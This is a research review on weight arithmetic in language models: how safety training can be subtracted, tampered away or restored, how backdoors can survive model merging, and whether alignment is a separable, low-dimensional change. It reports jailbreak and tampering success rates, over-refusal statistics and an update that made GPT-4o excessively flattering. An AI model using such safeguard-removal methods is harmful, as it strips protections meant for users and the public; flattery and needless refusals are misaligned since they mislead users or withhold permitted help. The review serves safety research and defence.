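The same weight arithmetic that transfers safety training to a model can also remove it. If a model refuses harmful requests because of a weight change Δ, anyone with enough access can subtract Δ to get back a model that doesn't refuse them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, names this as a risk of using weight arithmetic for alignment. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao et al., 2024) showed that shifts taken from small models can undo a much larger model's safeguards.

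Post-training can be removed because it seems to leave most of what a model learned in pretraining intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them.

### Releasing a base model with its chat version

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish both the base model and the chat model. Comparing the two shows the whole change that post-training made, including safety training. People who want a model that was never trained to refuse can also use the base model.

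*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that mixing a chat model with its base model adds no new risk, because a public base model is already the "Safety Floor". The researchers averaged the weights of two chat models, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with those of their respective base models. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen, so post-training evidently hadn't removed that knowledge.

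The argument is incomplete because base models are often bad at following any instruction, including a harmful one. A model that kept its ability to follow instructions but lost its refusals could therefore do more harm than the base model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *TamperBench*. After tampering, the chat versions of Llama 3 usually scored slightly higher for harmfulness than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers. Qwen3 models showed the opposite pattern.

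Withholding the base model would give little protection, since fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals without it. Withholding it would also prevent legitimate uses, including chat vectors for other languages and repair methods such as Safe LoRA.

### What token probabilities give away

If a company keeps its model's weights private but its API returns full token probabilities, outsiders could still apply a logit difference to the model. The probabilities also contain information about the model itself, as *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed for commercial APIs.

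Providers have limited what their interfaces return. OpenAI's went from 100 token scores per step for GPT-3 to five for GPT-3.5. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that OpenAI also stopped users' adjustments to token scores from affecting the top log-probabilities it returned, after the paper's researchers told the company they could recover hidden information about its models. According to the paper, such limits make extraction more expensive but don't rule it out. They also affect customers who want to adapt a model for ordinary purposes, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-3.5.

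### Steering as a defense

A provider that runs its own model has all the probabilities and can use them to make the model safer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, did this with a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained to return to a refusal even after an answer had started to comply. They combined its probabilities with those of a larger chat model:

P = P_large + α(P_small − P_large)

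Unlike proxy tuning, this moves the large model toward the small model itself. When α is between 0 and 1, the result is a weighted average of the two.

No fixed α worked well, because a high value made the large model less capable and a low one added too little safety. Wang and colleagues therefore let the small model draft each answer and measured how often the combined model accepted its tokens. Frequent acceptance suggests a harmless request, so the method uses a low α and relies mainly on tokens that both models rank highly. When the combined model accepts fewer tokens, the method raises α and also considers tokens that only one model ranks highly. This keeps a refusal available even if the large model gives it a low probability.

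The table shows the share of harmful answers when the response had already begun to comply, and accuracy on grade-school math. The ranges cover three versions of the safety test.

| Large model | Harmful answers: before | Harmful answers: after | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 33–35% | 4–10% | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2-chat 13B | 25–32% | 3–8% | 32.3 | 26.5 |
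| Vicuna 7B | 66–69% | 10–15% | 24.6 | 22.4 |

For Vicuna, the method did better than training the large model directly on the same kind of safety data, which left 21% to 27% of answers harmful and cut the math score to 11.0. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model's needless refusals rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, compared with 29.6% after direct training. Drafting also cut the 13-billion-parameter model's time per token by 29%. But that model lost almost a fifth of its math score, and Wang and colleagues did not test larger models.

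*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called logit-based steering, although it mainly changes the model's activations. The method uses logits to find tokens associated with refusals and tokens associated with dangerous answers. It then pushes the activations in selected layers toward the refusal tokens and away from the dangerous ones, more strongly when a request looks risky.

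The defense lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 38.5% to 31.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, and from 52.0% to 29.5% for a Llama 3 model without safety training. The first improvement is uncertain because the chat model's rate without the defense varied from about 33% to 38.5% across the group's experiments. The second is much larger, but nearly a third of jailbreaks still succeeded. Wong and colleagues did not report how often the defended models refused harmless requests.

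Both methods depend on whoever runs the model to keep them in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with a copy of the weights can turn off a safeguard that sits outside them. The protection for open-weight models therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

### Training models to resist tampering

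One approach is to train a model so that later changes don't easily undo its safeguards. Papers introducing such methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test these methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make these tests comparable. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Otherwise, a badly damaged model could look dangerous because it no longer refused, even though its answers were useless.

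Every model scored above 0.74 in its worst case, including five versions of Llama 3 with extra training to resist attacks. The most resistant used TAR, which simulates tampering during training. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Some of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

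Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Defenses did better when the researchers tuned them against a deliberately weak attack. In that setting, one called Booster cut the harmfulness score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07. But against a full-strength attack, both defenses tuned this way left scores of at least 0.82. How well a defense appears to work can therefore depend heavily on the attack, which may explain why the original papers and later tests disagree so much.

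### Filtering the pretraining data

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base model is more promising, because anyone who removes the safety training then gets a model that never learned the material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data so that the models would lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with questions about related but less dangerous biology. A quick search for listed terms cleared over 90% of documents. One version of the filter then used a small classifier to review some of the rest, while a stricter version removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

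The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but scored no better than chance on questions about the target topic that didn't list possible answers. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defenses withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

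O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not a large amount of training. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data, since the public dataset and test they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering can't stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Training on deliberately false documents about the topic didn't help, and often raised the models' scores.

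Filtering also seems to work only for specialized knowledge, not for general tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can produce abuse or comply with a harmful request without having learned any particular facts, so there is no small set of documents to remove. Filtering therefore can't fully replace refusals. It is also harder to apply to subjects such as computer security, where attack and defense rely on much the same knowledge.

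Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, their filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

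Restoring the medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge a model has already learned. With document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found. The two studies used different topics, model sizes and post-training defenses, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less data to recover, relative to their pretraining, though filtering held up better than unlearning as size increased.

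Token filtering did not stop a model from learning to refuse medical questions, which had been a worry because a model might need to know about a subject to refuse questions on it. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

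*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes an alternative to filtering called Selective Gradient Masking, which concentrates unwanted knowledge in chosen parameters during training so that developers can remove it. In tests that included removing biology learned from Wikipedia, the method preserved other knowledge better than filtering did and resisted harmful fine-tuning, but it makes pretraining less efficient.

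Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite an assessment of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models in which it was ineffective. Developers rarely report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why results differ.

### Losing safety by accident

People who reuse weight differences can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. In TamperBench, even harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to answer harmful requests, as it had when Llama 2-chat was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset. An update meant to add math or another language may therefore also make the recipient model less safe, and the many transfer studies that didn't test refusals would have missed this.

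A borrowed difference can also contain a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) merged the weight differences of six image classifiers, two of which had backdoors. The backdoors could survive the merge and affect tasks whose own classifiers were clean. This evidence comes only from image models, but *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that careless merging can also spread or amplify such faults in language models.

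It can be hard to trace a merged model's origins. Some methods infer a model's ancestry from its weights, but Casper and colleagues report that these methods mostly assume a single parent, while a recipient with a borrowed difference has at least two. Merging or fine-tuning can also make a model's hidden watermarks undetectable. For now, users mostly have to rely on developers to document which models they combined. The finished model also needs its own safety tests, since good results for the source and the recipient don't guarantee that the combination is safe.

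### The open-weight debate

Critics of open releases argue that because safeguards are easy to remove, developers should treat publication as irreversible. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence of harm, such as the finding that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

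Supporters of releasing model weights point to independent research, wider access and less concentration of power. The release of DeepSeek-R1, for example, let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Most of the experiments on weight differences also depended on developers publishing models from before and after post-training.

Casper and colleagues favor a mix of open and closed models. They think some models might be too easy to misuse if released openly, while keeping others closed could hold back science or give a few companies too much power. They also say it is unclear how much risk open models add beyond closed ones. One compromise is to release a model in stages, so developers can look for problems while they can still withdraw it.

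Developers can also test a model with its safeguards removed before they publish it, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) recommends. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten leading open-weight language models from 2025, each its developer's most downloaded. The documentation for six models mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, but only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of harmful fine-tuning, and none mentioned training the model to resist such fine-tuning.

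## Does transfer show that alignment is a separate module?

People who call alignment "modular" can mean four different things about the change that post-training makes:

- It is portable: adding it to another model gives that model much the same behavior.
- It is combinable: it works alongside other changes, such as training in a new language, without spoiling them.
- It is separable from capability: someone can add or remove it without affecting what the model knows or can do.
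- It is localized: it sits in a particular part of the model, such as certain layers, weights or directions.

A change can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a security patch may be portable, because it installs on several versions of a program, and combinable, because it works alongside other patches. But if it also edits hundreds of files and alters features unrelated to security, it is neither localized nor separable.

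Transfer experiments test portability directly. Adding a chat vector to a model that has learned a new language or subject also tests whether the two changes combine. Most experiments reveal little about separability, because they transfer the whole difference at once. They reveal even less about location, because adding a difference to every weight gives the same result whether the important entries are in one layer or all layers.

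### The argument from transfer

The case for a separate alignment module can be set out in four steps:

1. The difference between a model before and after post-training contains everything that post-training changed.
2. Adding this difference to another model gives it the same behavior.
3. If the change works in another model, it doesn't depend on the details of the model it came from.
4. A change that doesn't depend on the model around it is a separate module.

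Step 1 is true by definition, but "everything" includes new skills and habits as well as alignment. Step 2 is often only partly true, and an average score can hide this. Proxy tuning's average score hid that it closed far more of the gap on some tests than on others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) treats alignment as a set of skills that fine-tuning can damage separately, so a recipient model could learn to answer politely without learning to refuse.

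Preference ratings can be especially misleading, because a recipient that had picked up only the style of an assistant could score very well on them. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The chat copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the math copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers to these problems, preferred the chat copy's 84.4% of the time and the math copy's only 0.24%.

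A defender of modularity can reasonably reply that partial transfer still shows some portability, since a module might work imperfectly in a new model. But if transfer can be partial, each part of alignment needs its own test.

### Shared ancestry

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because most successful recipients of weight differences share an ancestor with the source. The source and recipient inherited the same features from pretraining, and the update may work only by adjusting those features. The OLMo experiments support this objection, since some updates harmed even other checkpoints from the same training run.

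Logit differences are the best reply, since they have transferred math and instruction-following between model families that share no weights. Safety behavior can transfer between families too. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to guide five larger models, four of them from other families. For each of the first few tokens, the method translates the Qwen model's 50 most likely tokens into the larger model's vocabulary and averages the two models' probabilities. It generates three candidate openings this way. The larger model then completes each one alone, and another model picks the safest answer.

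The average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on plainly harmful requests, but by only 1.5 points, to 21.0%, on a test of more elaborate jailbreaks. Needless refusals also increased. The Llama 3.1 base model refused 40.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 5.6%.

This is weaker evidence for a portable module than it seems, because the method mixes in the Qwen model's own probabilities instead of the difference that post-training made. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the Qwen chat model with its base version, the Llama model still refused about 25% to 52% of harmful requests, depending on the test. Safety training raised the refusal rate by only about 25 points. They conclude that safety is not intrinsic to a model's weights and can be transferred from one model to another. But refusals begin with similar words in most models, and a model that has begun to refuse will usually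 continue, so the Llama model may only be completing a refusal that the Qwen model started.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained a network to describe the activations of a Llama model and a Qwen model with one shared list of features. The paper then took a direction that made Llama flatter its users, translated it through this list, and used the result to produce the same behavior in Qwen. Separately trained models can therefore have similar internal features, but matching them here took a learned translation.

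### What else the difference carries

The portable change can include more than alignment, contrary to what step 4 assumes. Chat vectors have carried a tendency to reply in English, extrapolation has made answers longer, and most of the gain in MATH scores between Llama 3.0 and 3.1 came with the post-training update.

Some of these effects may be hard to separate from safety. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared the internal features that respond to harmful requests with those that identify the language of the text. The two kinds of features were closely linked in the late layers of Llama and Qwen models, where the safety signal was strongest, but not in Gemma. This might help explain why some models with a borrowed chat vector switched to English mainly when they refused, although the study didn't test chat vectors.

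Safety-vector methods try to isolate the part of the post-training change that is responsible for safety. Some of them restored refusals with almost no loss of performance on other tasks, which is evidence that safety is separable. However, only a few other skills were measured, so the isolated part may still affect more than safety.

### Weight disentanglement

Researchers have worked out a formal condition for when several changes can be combined. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call it weight disentanglement. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, τₜ the weight difference for task t, αₜ its strength and Dₜ the set of inputs that belong to the task. These sets must not overlap. A model f meets the condition if

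f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ

and if the combined model treats inputs outside all the tasks just as the pretrained model did. For example, after someone adds one difference for traffic signs and another for satellite photographs, the model should classify a traffic sign exactly as if it had only the traffic-sign difference.

In the image classifier CLIP, a violation meant that adding a second difference changed the model's answer on the first task. Violations were rare near the pretrained weights but common once the differences were scaled by more than 1. A randomly initialized network didn't have the property at all, so it seems to come from pretraining.

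A simpler explanation would be that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change linearly, so the effects of separate changes would add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying the same weight differences to a linear approximation of the network. Average accuracy with eight tasks combined fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the linear part alone was not enough. However, fine-tuning the linear approximation itself reduced interference between tasks and raised accuracy to 76.5%. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) likewise points out that disentanglement can come from the pretrained model or from how researchers construct the differences.

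The weight disentanglement condition fits alignment poorly because alignment isn't limited to its own set of inputs. A chat vector and a Chinese language update both have to affect the response to the same Chinese question, one by making the model answer it and the other by supplying the language. The condition therefore doesn't cover the successful combinations of chat vectors with new languages. It is more relevant to refusals, since an ideal safety vector would change the answers to harmful requests and leave all other answers unchanged.

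### The search for a safety subspace

Transfer is too indirect to show whether safety is separable from capability. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for a set of directions that affect safety and little else.

They began with two weight differences for each model: the developer's chat model minus the base model, and the base model's change after training only on safe answers to sensitive questions. They used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of each difference. They then split other updates into a part along these directions (inside the subspace) and a remainder (outside it), using the same kind of projection as LSSF.

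If the alignment directions were specific to safety, they should contain a larger share of the weight update from harmful training than from harmless training. The researchers fine-tuned each chat model once on 20,000 math problems and once on 4,000 harmful answers. The alignment directions contained about the same share of both updates, and no more than random directions did.

They then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and tested the resulting models on GSM8K (percentage correct) and on harmful requests (rated from 1 to 5 for harmfulness). The table shows the results with a quarter of the directions:

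| Model | Math: before → full update | Math: alignment directions | Math: random directions | Harm: before → full update | Harm: alignment directions | Harm: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 → 36 | 21 | 17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 → 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
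| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

Changes along the alignment directions usually affected both math and harmfulness more than changes along random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior in general, rather than safety in particular. The table supports this only loosely. As a share of the full update's effect, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for math in all five models. For Llama 2, it was 26% for harmfulness and 10% for math. The math scores are rounded and the differences are small, so this is at most a hint that the directions are partly specific to safety.

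Another experiment tried to remove the harm from a mixed update. The researchers trained Llama 2 on four parts math to one part harmful answers, which raised its math score from 20 to 30 and its harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08. They then deleted the part of the update inside the alignment subspace, which reduced both math ability and harmfulness. Deleting these directions reduced math ability more than deleting random ones did, without reducing harmfulness any further.

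Safe LoRA had better results with a similar projection, perhaps because it changed only selected layers and its tests used different tasks. But when Ponkshe and colleagues projected one layer at a time in a small Qwen model, they found no layer that separated safety from math.

They also checked whether some other set of directions might be specific to safety, by measuring how much the main directions of different updates overlap:

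overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ contain the main directions of the two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The result is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if there were a safety subspace, their updates should overlap the most. Instead, the harmful and math updates overlapped the most. Those two started from the same model and used similar training settings, which could explain part of the overlap. But that can't explain why, in the models trained only on safe answers, the math update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful update did.

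In the last experiment, the researchers applied the same overlap measure to activations. They gave models 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, and recorded the activations at the final token. Activations for the two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with those for the math prompts. Results were similar when harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals replaced the math prompts.

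Several checks ruled out simpler explanations. The projections didn't reduce general knowledge or cause needless refusals in the two models tested, and a model trained for safety with DPO showed the same pattern. The conclusion is that safety is entangled with general learning, so a defense that filters out harmful directions also removes useful ones.

Other researchers have found single directions in activations that switch refusals on and off. Ponkshe and colleagues say this is compatible with their results, because controlling refusals in one model doesn't show that safety has its own stable subspace. Their overlap measure could also miss such a direction. It compares the directions in which activations vary most, and a direction that controls refusals may account for little of the variation. The study considered only linear subspaces. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed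 Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety is mixed with other concepts in a model's raw activations, but becomes separable after a sparse autoencoder translates them into a larger set of simpler features.

### Training safety to be separable

Safety may also be easier to separate if developers train for it. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts each safety update to directions that leave the model's processing of general tasks unchanged, and reports almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the part of a safety update that conflicts with existing abilities, and finds that this balances safety and ability better than standard training. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a model learned safety from a teacher whose activations on ordinary prompts had shifted severely,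 but the student's activations on those prompts barely changed.

These methods show that a safety change can be largely separable, but their need for special constraints suggests that ordinary post-training often doesn't produce a separable change. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found that in the middle and later layers of two models, the direction associated with better reasoning pointed slightly away from the one associated with safety. Improving a model's reasoning would therefore tend to make it slightly less safe.

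### Whether safety sits in one place

If safety were localized, different sets of harmful questions should lead researchers to the same part of the model. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with four published methods, including NLSR, for finding safety-related weights, neurons or layers. They ran each method with ten sets of questions and divided the number of entries found in all ten results by the number found in at least one.

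For most models and methods, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell sharply once the researchers excluded entries that also mattered for ordinary requests. NLSR's overlap on Llama 3 dropped from 0.39 to 0.08, while on Mistral it was only 0.01 even before the exclusion. The researchers couldn't reproduce the layer-based method's final step.

This is good evidence against a single, clearly bounded safety region, but not against safety being localized to some degree. An entry counts toward the overlap only if all ten results share it, which is a strict requirement. NLSR selects 20% of entries, and ten random selections of that size would share practically none, so an overlap of 0.39 suggests a real common core. However, nine of the ten sets came from the same larger dataset, which probably raised the overlap. A method can repair safety in one place even if repairs elsewhere would also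 work, and Li and colleagues note that their results don't mean the methods fail in practice.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Transfer may work because post-training adds very little. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023), which describes a chat model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, the recipient model already has most of what it needs, and the transferred difference only has to supply the format. Even then, the change could be spread throughout the model rather than contained in a separate module.

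Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 prompts, then fed its answers to the base model one token at a time to see how highly it ranked each next token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and became rarer later in an answer. When the chat model named the Chihuahua in answer to a question about dogs, the base model also predicted that name, given the opening words of the answer.

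If post-training changes little about a model, a prompt might be enough to produce similar behavior. The URIAL method gives a base model general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. In published tests, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat the chat versions of Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that on the first turn of MT-Bench conversations, the URIAL prompt matched the official chat versions only for those same two models. On the second turn, it did significantly worse than the chat models, possibly because each of its examples contains only one exchange.

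Tests with right and wrong answers are also less favorable to the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues found that about 100 examples were enough to teach the format of a math solution, but accuracy kept rising as a power law with more examples. They take this as evidence that post-training improves reasoning as well as style, though the model could also be learning to use existing skill more reliably. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from changing only its output layer. Changing that layer was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it left a gap on math and TruthfulQA.

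Part of the disagreement is over what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on a task T when it can use the model's weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many otherwise complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three models tested had scored above 29.6% without help.

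Short programs weren't always enough. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 6 gigabytes of added information to reach its best math score. After post-training, both models tested gained little from programs longer than about a kilobyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. However, both models' post-training data included the training sets for these tests, which may account for part of the effect.

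Reinforcement learning also changes few tokens, but those changes strongly affect accuracy. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained on math problems. The two made nearly identical predictions at more than 83% of positions. The team then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' predictions clearly differed. Replacing 7.8% of the tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 44%, about the trained model's level. Replacing about 10% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered accuracy back to 8%.

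A low share of changed tokens is therefore poor evidence that a change is superficial. At the changed positions, though, over 80% of the trained model's top choices were already among the base model's top three. This fits a version of the hypothesis in which training mainly selects among things the base model could already do. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions, and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that many of the words it shifted were unrelated to the task.

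How far reinforcement learning moves a model from its base also depends on the method. The method introduced in *Rebellious Student* (2026) raised tokens with a base-model probability below 0.1% to the top choice more than ten times as often as the comparison methods did. At the positions that changed most, only about half of the trained model's 20 most likely tokens were also in the base model's top 20.

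## Is the transferable change low-dimensional?

A change that affects every part of a model could still be simple if a few numbers were enough to describe it. Researchers often call post-training "low-dimensional", but they mean at least four different things:

- A single line: moving the weights different distances in one direction strengthens or weakens the trained behavior.
- Low rank: the change to each weight matrix is a combination of only a few simple patterns.
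- A nearly straight path: the weights keep moving in about the same direction during training, so early checkpoints predict later ones.
- Few tokens: the change alters the model's choices at only a small share of positions, as proxy tuning did.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a low-rank change could affect every token, and a full-rank change could leave most tokens unchanged.

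### Scaling a full-rank change

A matrix has rank 1 if all its rows are multiples of a single row. It then picks up only one pattern in its input and adds only one pattern to its output. Here are two possible changes to a weight matrix with two rows and two columns:

| Change | First row | Second row | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |

B has the highest rank possible for its size, but a single number λ can scale it just as it can scale A. Multiplying B by any nonzero λ leaves its rank at 2. For example, half of B has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), which is still a rank-2 matrix. Successfully scaling a weight change, as ExPO does, is therefore no evidence that the change has low rank.

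Any two checkpoints lie on a line, so what matters is how the model behaves along it. *OPDArena* (2026) scaled the weight changes of five models by factors from 0 to 2. The best factors were below 1 for supervised fine-tuning and above 1 for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Reinforcement learning also preserved other abilities over a wider range of factors.

### The rank of each weight change

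In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after several kinds of preference training and reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not noticeably changed, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. But in the four models whose ranks they report, the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. These changes were sparse but not low-rank, like B, which is half zeros.

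A tiny random change to a matrix can raise its exact rank as much as a large one can. It is more useful to look at the rank-1 components from singular value decomposition, ordered by size. For B, the largest component has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0).

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the largest component of the change that reinforcement learning made to each weight matrix. They scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting models had 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The share of the gain can be lower. If training raised a score from 50 to 80, a model scoring 79.2 would have 99% of the accuracy but 97% of the gain. The method didn't work for supervised fine-tuning or distillation, which made changes 10 to 100 times as large and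 needed many more components.

A change can have one component that is much more useful than the rest and still be far from rank 1. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that most of the reasoning gain came from the largest component, even though the other components together made up most of the change. The paper suggests that these smaller components support safety and robustness, which a math test would not measure. Whether one component dominates may also depend on how long training lasts. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), one component dominated the change to the output layer after 500 steps with every method tested, but with longer training this was no longer true for some methods.

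Another approach is to limit how many numbers training can adjust. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, which control fixed random patterns across the matrices of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, since the model scored 88.2% without this training in another group's evaluation.

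In a broader comparison across six math benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3 before training, 50.1 after training 13 parameters, 53.2 after training 196, and 55.2 after training all 7.6 billion. The math-specialized Qwen2.5 benefited less, and training 196 parameters closed only 29% of its gap to full training. These results show that a very small change can be enough for large gains in math, but they don't show that ordinary training makes such a small change.

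### Forecasting later checkpoints

Predicting later checkpoints from earlier ones is a stronger test than fitting a line to a finished training run. The fit is weak evidence because the line was chosen to match the data.

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, first published in January, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a line to each weight over the course of training, in 12 reinforcement learning runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The median R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was between 0.73 and 0.87. The median was similar for the log-probabilities of individual tokens. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. A supervised fine-tuning run had a median of only 0.43, though its learning rate was 1,000 times as high as in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

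They attribute the straight paths to noise. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a good step in a failed solution is penalized. Only patterns that appear in many successful solutions remain after averaging. In support of this, randomly reversing the training signal for some tokens in supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² to 0.58.

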